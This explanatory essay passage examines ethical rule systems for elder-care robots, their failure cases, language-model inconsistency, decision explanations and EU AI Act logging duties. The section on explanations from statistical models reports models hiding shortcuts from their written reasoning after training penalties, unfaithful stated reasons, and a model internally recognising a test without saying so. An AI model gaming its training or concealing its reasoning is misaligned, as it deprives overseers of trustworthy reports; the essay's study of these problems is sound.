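2. unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage her,
3. unless the robot has already encouraged her, in which case ask her on the screen how she wants to go on,
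4. unless the exercises have caused her physical problems, in which case tell her that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

Most people would take the last line to cover any patient whom the exercises have hurt. The software applies it more narrowly, because each exception sits inside the one before. For a patient in pain who has stopped exercising, the results are:

| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | What the robot does |
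|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Yes | No | Encourages her |
| Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts the nurse |

One rule applies only once a patient has stopped exercising, and it gives another exercise to a determined patient who hurts her knee on the eighth repetition and struggles on to the tenth. While she is still exercising, a companion rule has the robot encourage her if she complains of being tired, unless she prefers to exercise in silence.

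The mealtime rule has the same fault. Under its last exception, the robot alerts the nurse when a patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). But the robot reaches that exception only if the patient is in REM sleep. If she is awake and not ready for her meal, it just reminds her to eat.

De Sanctis and colleagues ordered the exercise rule this way so that the robot would respond in proportion and not interrupt the session whenever a patient merely lacked motivation. They also acknowledge that severe physical problems should be handled by the robot's main program, outside the ethical rules. That is sensible for a patient who collapses, but a sore knee is not a severe problem, and the last exception seems meant to cover problems like it.

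The reply also depends on which part of the robot has priority. Because the ethical rules override other plans, the robot could show the next exercise even if the main program was set to pause the session. The designers would have to make sure that the main program's safety checks override the ethical rules.

Part of the problem comes from translating English into logic. The software follows the translation by Troquard and colleagues. In a footnote, they mention another way of grouping the exceptions, in which the last exception that applies prevails. Both groupings give the curtain rule the same duties in every case, so the difference can't be seen in the standard example. In the exercise rule, the alternative would bring the nurse to any patient in pain who had stopped exercising. It would also make the robot question a patient who had needed encouragement earlier but then finished her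 set, which is a much smaller mistake.

### When the robot lacks a fact

A rule can also go wrong because the robot lacks information. If the camera fails, a robot using the answer set programming (ASP) version of the curtain rule assumes that the resident is undressed and not highly distressed, while a robot using the classical version assumes nothing.

| What the robot knows about a resident who asks for open curtains | Classical version | ASP version |
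|---|---|---|
| She is calm, but may or may not be dressed | No definite duty | Leave them closed and say why |
| She is undressed, but may or may not be highly distressed | No definite duty | Leave them closed and say why |
| She is highly distressed, but may or may not be dressed | Open them | Open them |

In the first two rows, the classical formulas entail that the robot must either open the curtains or leave them closed and explain, but they don't determine which. The ASP version always produces an instruction, which in the first row at least protects the resident's privacy.

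The second row is more worrying. The rule's last exception is meant for people in great distress, but in the ASP version it never applies when the robot cannot measure distress. The same convention therefore leads to caution when one fact is missing but to risk when another is, and nobody may have considered the two cases separately.

Software can detect a missing instruction more easily than a doubtful one. A designer could have the robot ask the resident whether she is dressed whenever the formulas yield no duty. ASP can do this too, because it can distinguish "known to be undressed" from "not known to be dressed". But the designer has to write the extra rule, and may not think of it because the program appears to work without it.

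### A fire and a neighbour's insulin

The rules that the robot Hal learned from judged cases are short enough to check against new situations by hand. Under one of them, it is unethical for a resident to go out if she has tested positive for COVID-19. In an example from Dyoub and colleagues, a resident called Sara asks Hal for help getting down to the gym. Hal has a record that she tested positive two days ago, infers that helping her would be unethical, and refuses and gives its reasons.

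Even this takes more than the learned rule, which applies only if the resident is positive when she goes out. One training case approves an outing one time step after a positive entry, so another part of Hal's program has to keep Sara listed as positive for the right number of days.

Suppose she is still listed as positive when the fire alarm sounds, and she asks Hal to help her out of the building. The rule makes helping her unethical because she is positive and would be going out, and it has no condition for a fire alarm. A robot that could depart from a rule for a resident's good, like Ramanayake and Nallur's, might still help her leave.

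As a safeguard, Dyoub and colleagues have Hal ask its human teacher, Robin, about cases that no rule covers. But Hal can't recognise the evacuation as a new case, because it already has a rule about positive residents who go out, and its vocabulary doesn't distinguish the evacuation from the trip to the gym. It would therefore apply that rule when it shouldn't, without asking Robin.

The insulin rule fails in a more ordinary situation. It makes taking a resident's insulin unethical unless the record shows that she is not diabetic. Suppose a woman without diabetes keeps her husband's insulin in her room, and another resident, Carla, asks Hal to fetch it. The rule allows this even though the woman has not agreed to it. The teacher approved all three training cases with non-diabetic residents, perhaps assuming that they had consented. The rule also depends only on the person who loses the insulin,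 not on whether Carla should be injecting a drug prescribed for someone else, although the wrong dose could kill her.

A rule based on duties, like the ones GenEth learns, would have a better chance in the fire. It compares actions, and leaving Sara in a burning building would score very badly on the duty to prevent harm. But somebody or something has to produce that score, so the robot needs a way to perceive the fire and connect it with harm to Sara.

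### The same question in different words

A language model would probably handle the fire well, because its training text describes many fires and it can process the alarm, the test result and the request together. It is less dependable because a change that should make no difference can alter its answer.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the answers of language models and people to moral dilemmas. People tend to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm they cause by acting, which psychologists call omission bias. The models had this bias more strongly. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. 404 Media describes a dilemma about a roommate in which the answer was "no" to both wordings.

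For a care robot, the two questions might be "Should I tell the nurse that she refused her heart tablet?" and "Should I keep her refusal from the nurse?" If the model answers "no" to both, what the robot does depends on which question its programmer wrote. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models showed these biases in everyday situations as well as in artificial dilemmas, while people did not show them in the everyday situations. Cheung and colleagues trace the biases to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so the biases are probably a side effect of making the models pleasant to talk to.

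Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences did not hold, because the presentation of the options had distorted the answers. This is a problem for anyone choosing a robot based on a published test of its values.

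These studies used older models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models, which are far more capable, are also consistent. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

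On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model of the kind a robot might need, scored 18.6%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy was 97.8%. If its errors were spread at random, it would get sixteen correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It did better because its errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

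Models probably make mistakes less often in ordinary work than on the exam, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working alone answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly. They did best on visual questions, where the models did worst, so a nurse cannot predict the robot's mistakes from what she finds easy.

None of the questions was about ethics, but in about 8% of wrong answers the model made an error that matters a good deal for care robots. It answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with an altered key condition. Unforeseen situations are often familiar ones with a detail changed. Suppose a resident grumbles every morning and then takes her tablet, but refuses today because her daughter has already given it to her.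 A model that mistakes this refusal for her usual grumbling will press her to take a second dose.

### Errors of perception and errors of judgement

About 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test were errors of visual perception. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects, and they also had trouble with partly hidden objects. The share depends on the mix of questions, 58% of which included a picture. Extra reasoning did little to prevent these errors, so it would not help a care robot that overlooks a tablet behind a teacup. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3.1 points on visual ones.

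Robots with hand-written or learned rules can make these errors too, since they usually rely on a similar statistical model to detect whether a patient is wincing.

Engineers can separate the two kinds of error by giving the robot the correct facts and checking whether it still does the wrong thing. The exercise rule fails this check, because even with a flawless pain detector the robot shows the next exercise to a patient who finished her set. Hal's COVID-19 rule fails it too, since nobody is mistaken about Sara's test or her request. For a model that goes straight from video to a decision, engineers can run a rougher check by describing the scene accurately in words and seeing whether the decision changes. If it does, the original mistake was probably an error in perception.

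Sometimes an ethical choice limits what the robot can perceive. In *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022), a robot watches over a sleeping resident from the far side of her room because she has not agreed to close-up filming. For a while, it cannot detect any movement from there. She may be lying still, or something may be wrong. Moving closer would give the robot better data but go against her wishes, so a better detector would help only if it worked from the distance she allows.

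### Noticing a failure and repairing it

Anyone who checks the exercise rule line by line can find its fault before a patient gets hurt. The fault still went unnoticed in the interviews with four experts and in the 750 test cases, whose expected answers came from the same rules.

The designers can repair this by adding a separate rule that suspends the session and alerts the nurse whenever the exercises have caused physical problems. They also have to limit the original rule to patients without such problems, or the robot will have duties both to suspend the session and to show the next exercise. Moving the check for pain to the top of the list of exceptions would make things worse, because the other exceptions would then be nested inside it and the robot would encourage a patient in pain who had done too few repetitions.

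Staff can load the corrected rules while the robot is running. De Sanctis and colleagues found that the time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of defaults and exceptions. But sets with about 300 still took less than a third of a second, and the rehabilitation robot has only about two dozen. A home is more likely to have too few people who understand how all the exceptions fit together than to find the software too slow.

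To repair a learned rule, Robin could enter the evacuation as a new case and judge that Sara may go out. In Hal's vocabulary, however, this case is the same as two earlier ones that the teacher judged unethical, so no rule can fit all three verdicts. Robin can tell from the contradiction that a term is missing. Once "fire" is added, the program can learn that going out is unethical if the resident is positive and there is no record of a fire. This repair depends on the smoke detector, though, and a gas leak would need another case. Robin could add the broader term "emergency" instead, but would then have to decide what counts as one.

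The insulin rule needs more work because the three approved cases don't record whether the residents consented. A new case about a resident who has not consented would show that consent matters, but under negation as failure, the program would treat the residents in the approved cases as not having consented either. Robin would have to find out whether they had.

People may not notice when a statistical model is wrong, because a mistaken answer can sound as confident as a correct one. In Kelly and colleagues' test, OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of the failures examined, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. A home could have the robot ask the model each important question several times, in different words, and call a person if the answers disagree. This would catch a model that answers "no" to two opposite wordings of a question, and many of the errors that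 the model makes only some of the time, but not those it makes every time.

People can also infer less from a single mistake by a model. Once a nurse finds the gap in the exercise rule, she knows exactly which patients it affects. In Kelly and colleagues' test, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. Fifteen of the 18 models failed one version of a spatial puzzle, although they rarely failed the other three versions. If a robot mishandles one resident's refusal, its engineers cannot assume either that it mishandles similar refusals or that it handles them well.

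The usual remedy is retraining, and its results are mixed. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared 52 models with people on dilemmas about self-driving cars, and found that updates did not necessarily bring a model's judgements closer to people's. The trend is better on simple questions, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on Kelly and colleagues' measure of consistency and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. An update can therefore remove many errors that nobody has listed, which adding an exception to a rule rarely does. But the home has to repeat its own tests after every update, because the new model may fail in cases that the old one got right.

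Developers also have to decide which biases to correct. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that cognitive biases are harder to remove than social ones because they pervade language, and that somebody must choose which of them a model should keep. For example, a robot with a preference for inaction rightly leaves a resident alone when she refuses a vitamin, but the same preference could leave the nurse uninformed when she refuses a heart drug. Weakening the preference everywhere would make the robot better at handling the heart drug refusal but more of a nuisance about the vitamin.

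### Keeping robots out of moral decisions

In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey describes two responses to the limits of existing systems. One is to keep trying to build robots with some ethical ability, and the other is to keep robots out of situations that demand it. She sees value in both but thinks the second is more responsible.

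Her argument depends on her view that a situation calls for moral competence when the right answer is ambiguous and someone has to interpret what is going on between people. Stopping someone from falling into a hole doesn't call for it, so she regards Winfield's robots as safe rather than ethical. She would similarly describe the Andersons' work as being about patient reminders. Deciding which of an older person's activities to help with and which to prevent does require moral competence, but robots do not understand people's needs or the effects of their own actions well enough to do this, and she thinks they are unlikely to in the near future. Calling them "ethical" hides this limitation and makes it easier for the people who deploy them to forget their own responsibility for the results.

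In 2017, Sharkey pointed out that every working system was confined to a narrow task. A language model can now respond sensibly to almost any situation that someone describes, but her point about responsibility does not depend on how capable the machines are. She also has a newer argument from the consistency results, because a model that can discuss any refusal may still handle the same refusal differently on different days.

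Wendell Wallach had defended the first response by arguing that engineers would discover the limits of moral machines by testing them. Sharkey replied that developers want to show off a system's strengths, and that its limits are usually obvious without a test. Her second point holds for Hal's rules, which anyone can compare with a fire drill on paper. It is much less true of statistical models, since nobody could have predicted from a description of the 15 models which version of the spatial puzzle they would fail. Moor argued for building explicit ethical agents because people want machines to treat them well, and because more powerful machines need a more powerful ethics. He also expected the attempt to teach people something about ethics, and Sharkey agrees with him about that.

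Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner (2022) argue in *A Metaethical Reflection* that, unless a person supervises it constantly, even a robot that does only dull or dirty jobs needs some version of ethics to avoid doing harm. In a nursing home, avoiding collisions is not enough, because the robot may also need to recognise that a resident is in danger. They think it may be justifiable to program robots to follow formal laws and professional codes, but that there are currently too many concerns to deploy a robot that tries to reason like a human.

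A robot can also do the task and leave the hard decision to a person. It would bring the tablet, and if the resident refused, a nurse would decide what to do. This answers much of Sharkey's objection, but it has drawbacks. Ramanayake and Nallur point out that an unnecessary alert can take a care worker away from someone who needs her more, which defeats one of the main purposes of the robot. They suggest that the decision to call should depend on who is available and how long they would take to arrive. The person who answers may also defer to the robot. Borenstein and colleagues note that people have trusted robots too much even in simulated emergencies, so a nurse who hears "she refused, but it doesn't seem serious" may not go and look.

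The robot also has to recognise when to hand over to a person, and the failures above show how it can fail to do so. The exercise rule included an instruction to alert the nurse, but some patients in pain could never trigger it, and Hal had no reason to ask its teacher. Simple triggers would be safer than relying on the robot to recognise a moral problem. The robot could call someone whenever an alarm sounds, a patient reports pain or a resident refuses a drug on a short list. This would produce some needless calls, but staff would know about those and could adjust the list, whereas they might never find out about a call that the robot should have made and didn't.

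## Whether the robot can explain its decisions

In the earlier example, a resident refuses her heart tablet and asks the robot not to tell the nurse, but the robot tells the nurse anyway. The resident will probably want a short, true explanation that she can follow. Her daughter, who thinks the robot should have kept quiet, wants to contest the decision, so she needs to know which fact or rule to dispute and who can change it. If the family makes a formal complaint, an investigator will have to reconstruct what happened that morning from records, because the robot's software may have changed since then.

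It is not obvious whose objections should count most. *Situated Participatory Design* (2023) reports interviews with caregivers in assisted living. All of them wanted some supervision of the robot but also thought residents should be able to make requests of it. One described how to preserve people's dignity and choices while doing what was safest as an "ethical question".

Each approach could offer these three people something different:

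| Approach | To the resident | To her daughter | To an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | "It is dangerous to miss this tablet, and the nurse didn't know." | The rule, and the pharmacy entry that lists the tablet as dangerous to miss | The conditions that held, with times, and the version of the rule in use |
| Learned symbolic rule | "Keeping quiet could have led to harm." | The clause that applied, the duty scores and the judged case behind the clause | The rule, scores and cases as they stood that morning |
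| Statistical model | "I was worried about your heart. Shall we talk to the nurse together?" | A fluent argument, which may not be what produced the decision | The model's version, input and output, and any reasoning it wrote down |

### Tracing a hand-written rule

Suppose the home uses the SLEEC rule for refused tablets, with its exceptions for a dangerous missed dose and for a nurse who already knows. The robot's record of the decision could be four lines long:

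- 08:04, speech recogniser: the resident has refused the tablet.
- 08:04, pharmacy record: missing this tablet is dangerous.
- 08:04, care log: the nurse does not know.
- 08:05, first exception applies: tell the nurse.

The robot can turn these lines into a sentence for the resident. It can also find out what would have changed the decision by altering one fact at a time and applying the rule again. If the tablet had been safe to miss, or the nurse had already known, the robot would have accepted the refusal. Removing the request for secrecy would not change the decision, because the rule has no condition for it.

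A faithful answer to the resident would therefore include the unwelcome fact that her request made no difference. The answer would also help her daughter, who could ask the home to add an exception for such requests. The daughter might instead find a factual mistake, such as a pharmacy record that nobody updated after the doctor stopped the drug last week.

De Sanctis and colleagues make explanation itself a duty. Three of their nine rules for the rehabilitation robot require it to give a reason: when it withholds a patient's data, refuses food between meals, and brings the planned meal to someone who wanted something else. The robot withholds data if the patient has not consented or if the person asking has no authority to see it, and a standard apology would hide which of these was the reason. But telling a daughter that her mother has withheld consent may reveal something her mother wanted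 to keep private. The designers therefore have to decide how much of the true reason the robot may tell each person.

A robot with written rules cannot explain its decisions unless somebody builds it to do so. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield concedes that his harm-predicting robot, which he calls an "ethical zombie", could not justify its decisions afterwards. A log of the robot's simulations would probably have supplied much of the explanation.

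### Tracing a learned rule to its cases

With a learned rule, the chain continues back to the cases that people judged. If the robot uses the GenEth rule for notifying an overseer, the chain is:

1. The robot decides to tell the nurse.
2. Compared with silence, telling her has differentials of +2 for minimising harm, 0 for benefit and −2 for autonomy.
3. These satisfy the clause that requires a differential of at least 1 for minimising harm.
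4. The clause comes from a case in which a patient refused a medicine that she had to take at a particular time to avoid harm. The ethicist judged that the robot should notify the overseer.

GenEth stores the links between cases, features and duties, and can show every case that a clause covers. The robot can also repeat the comparison for any other action the resident asks about, such as reminding her again after breakfast.

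Most people will find it easier to dispute a case than a bound on a differential. The daughter can point out that the patient in the training case never asked for secrecy. If the ethicist agrees that this matters, she can enter the mother's refusal as a new case with the opposite verdict. The program will detect that the two cases have the same scores and prompt her to specify what distinguishes them.

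An ethicist considered a patient who would not respond to a reminder at all. Only a small benefit was at stake, and the scores matched an earlier case in which the robot should not notify anyone, but the ethicist thought the overseer should know. Resolving this contradiction led to a new duty to maximise interaction and a clause for it in the rule. The daughter's objection could similarly lead to a duty to keep confidences.

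### What a trace leaves out

Dyoub and colleagues argue that verified ethical behaviour isn't enough to justify trust in a machine, and that the machine must also be able to tell an average user that it produced an output "because x,y,z". Logical rules suit this well because the program reaches its conclusion from a rule's conditions, but the explanation goes back only as far as those conditions.

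Under the meal rule that De Sanctis and colleagues wrote, if a patient wants a dish outside his diet, the robot explains why he should keep to the diet and brings the planned meal. If he is "particularly distressed", it brings a different dish that the diet allows. A patient who gets the planned meal can learn that the robot did not count him as particularly distressed, but he can't check that judgement because the rule gives no test for distress. By contrast, the software defines a room as "too warm" at 26°C or above, which anyone can check with a thermometer.

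If a neural network judges distress from the patient's face and voice, a reader can trace the robot's decision back only as far as the network's output. Fuzzy logic would add some readable steps, but someone would still have to justify the cut-off for distress.

A trace also cannot show that the rule is right. The notes on the meal rule list the principles it serves and sacrifices, but don't explain why the trade-off was worth making. To understand that, a patient would need the arguments people gave when they wrote the rule. It would help if care homes kept minutes of their SLEEC consultations and linked each exception to the concern behind it. A learned rule can be traced back only to the ethicist's verdict, unless she wrote down her reasons.

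### Explanations from statistical models

The simplest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. If the resident asks why the robot told the nurse, the model generates an answer from the conversation so far, as it would any other text. It does this after making the decision, and nothing forces the answer to match the calculation that produced the decision.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed how far a language model's stated reasons can differ from the causes of its answer. They gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned this pattern. The explanations instead gave reasons based on the content of the question, which were often plausible.

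Engineers can also test a model from outside, by removing part of a description and measuring how the output changes. Suppose the model gives "tell the nurse" a probability of 92%. Removing the word "heart" lowers this to 35%, while removing the request for secrecy lowers it only to 91%. The output apparently depended on the type of tablet and hardly at all on the request.

This tests the model's behaviour, which is better than relying on the model's own explanation, but it can miss a reason. If the description contains both "heart tablet" and "dangerous to miss", either phrase alone might be enough to produce the decision. Removing one at a time would then change nothing, and both would look irrelevant. Engineers could remove phrases in pairs or larger groups, but a description with 20 phrases has 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in total.

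Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer partly depends on this text, so it is usually a better guide than an explanation written afterwards. The written reasoning can still leave things out, and training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

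Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Language about shortcuts in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the training penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

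This was a small run on a model that Google did not release, but a robot's developers could easily make the same mistake. If they penalise the robot's model for writing "she is tired, so she will give in", the robot may still approach residents when they are tired but stop writing down why.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

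*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning these numbers into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description that omits important information tends to score badly. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. In a care robot, the method might reveal that the model had classed a resident as confused, even though its written reasoning mentioned only the drug.

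But the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and a fluent description could contain details that the activation does not. Lindsey considers this kind of translation promising but not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Even a reliable version would be more useful to an investigator than to a resident. It requires access to the model's activations, which a home renting a model over the internet would not normally have.

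### Answering in the resident's own terms

Language models are much better than a rule trace at conversation. If the resident asks what harm one missed tablet could do, the hand-written rule contains only the entry "dangerous". A language model can describe what the drug does, in her first language if she prefers, and try again more simply if she looks puzzled. Her reply might also reveal that she thought the tablet was for her knees, and so meant to refuse a different medicine from the one the robot offered. The four-line record could not show this misunderstanding.

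Designers can combine the two by giving the language model the record and letting it choose the words but not the reasons. A fixed opening sentence could state the actual reason, and the model could answer follow-up questions. The model might still add a false and insulting reason, such as that the resident had seemed confused, when the record contains nothing about confusion. If the robot stores its spoken answer with the record, staff can at least compare them.

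### How people respond to a robot's reasons

When a robot doesn't explain its actions, people tend to come up with their own explanation. *Expecting, understanding, relating, and interacting* asked older, middle-aged and younger adults about conversations in which a robot behaved awkwardly, for instance by talking about pain while someone was watching television. Seven participants, two of them older adults, thought the robot failed to understand the person's motives. Five, also including two older adults, thought the robot's motives conflicted with the person's, for instance when the robot insisted on pursuing its own. A resident whose robot reports her without giving a reason could easily conclude that it is spying on her.

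A gesture may not help to explain a robot's failure. In an online experiment reported in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup. They did not know that the cup was slightly out of its reach. Participants wanted an explanation in all six versions of the experiment, which differed in how the robot moved and whether it shook its head. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed, although it had been unable to do the task.

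The content of the explanation matters too. Participants in *REX* (2024) rated a robot significantly higher on trust and satisfaction when it explained the reasoning behind a conflict and its repair than when it only named the type of conflict. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) used data from 89 people to compare three kinds of explanation from a robot that had to obey norms. The kind of explanation accounted for about 25% of the variation in how well people understood what the robot was trying to communicate, and about 12% of the variation in trust. The paper's own method was clearly easier to understand than both alternatives, but its advantage in trust over one of them was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.060).

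In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to give them immediate help. Their trust in the robot had been rising, fell after the refusal and then gradually recovered. Among people who heard an explanation, the drop in average trust after the refusal was not significant. It would take a longer game to show whether trust also recovers fully without an explanation.

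The largest set of experiments, with 3,596 participants, concerned robots that broke one norm to uphold another. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* distinguishes an explanation, which gives the reason for an act, from a justification, which also gives the norm or value that the act upheld. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even among people who morally disagreed with the robot's action. The resident might therefore accept "I told the nurse because your safety comes before a secret" more readily than being told only that missing the tablet was dangerous.

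This is encouraging for a robot that lives with people who dislike some of its decisions. But a justification that softens disapproval of a good decision may do the same for a bad one, so trust is the wrong measure for the daughter's purposes. A better experiment would include some wrong decisions and test whether the explanations helped people spot them.

The reason also has to be one that a robot could plausibly have. In an experiment by Vonasch, a person or a robot offered someone a cookie together with two dollars, and justified the offer by saying that they had eaten cookies with friends. People found this reason implausible when it came from a robot, which made them more suspicious of hidden costs, less trusting and less likely to accept. A care robot that claims to have been worried about a resident's heart may have the same problem. However, the firefighting game and the cookie experiment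 were very different from a care home, where a resident with dementia may need to hear the reason again every morning.

### Recorders, standards and law

An investigator needs evidence that does not depend on how convincing the robot sounds. In 2017, Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, to log its sensor readings, actions and internal decisions. For the refused tablet, a useful log would show what the robot heard, where it got the information that missing the tablet was dangerous, which version of the rules it was using and when it contacted the nurse.

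A robot with a statistical model should also store the exact model version, input and settings, so that investigators can run the decision again. Many models generate text partly at random, so a single rerun may not reproduce the original answer. The log also reduces residents' privacy, because it may contain recordings from their bedrooms. The home has to decide how long to keep the recordings and who may open them.

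IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels cover documentation and training. At level 3, users can ask the robot why it has just done something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. For investigators, the levels mainly concern data recorders, and the higher levels also cover the reasons for decisions.

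A robot with hand-written rules can answer level 4 questions by applying its rules to the imagined situation. A language model can answer them too, but its prediction of its own behaviour may be wrong. Engineers could get a more reliable answer by presenting the imagined situation to the model as real and recording what it decides.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its most relevant duties do not apply yet. Since 2 August 2026, makers of systems that talk with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, makers will also have to provide automatic logging, effective human oversight and enough information for the organisation using the system to interpret its output. That organisation will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.

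An amendment in July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. This could include a robot that infers distress from a resident's face, because the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, which would include a robot that counts as a medical device and needs outside certification. A robot that only gives reminders may fall into neither group.

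The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems that are high-risk because of their use, so it will probably matter little before December 2027. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether telling a nurse about one refused tablet is significant enough. If it is, the care home will have to explain the robot's role and the main elements of the decision, which it can do only if the robot kept a usable record.
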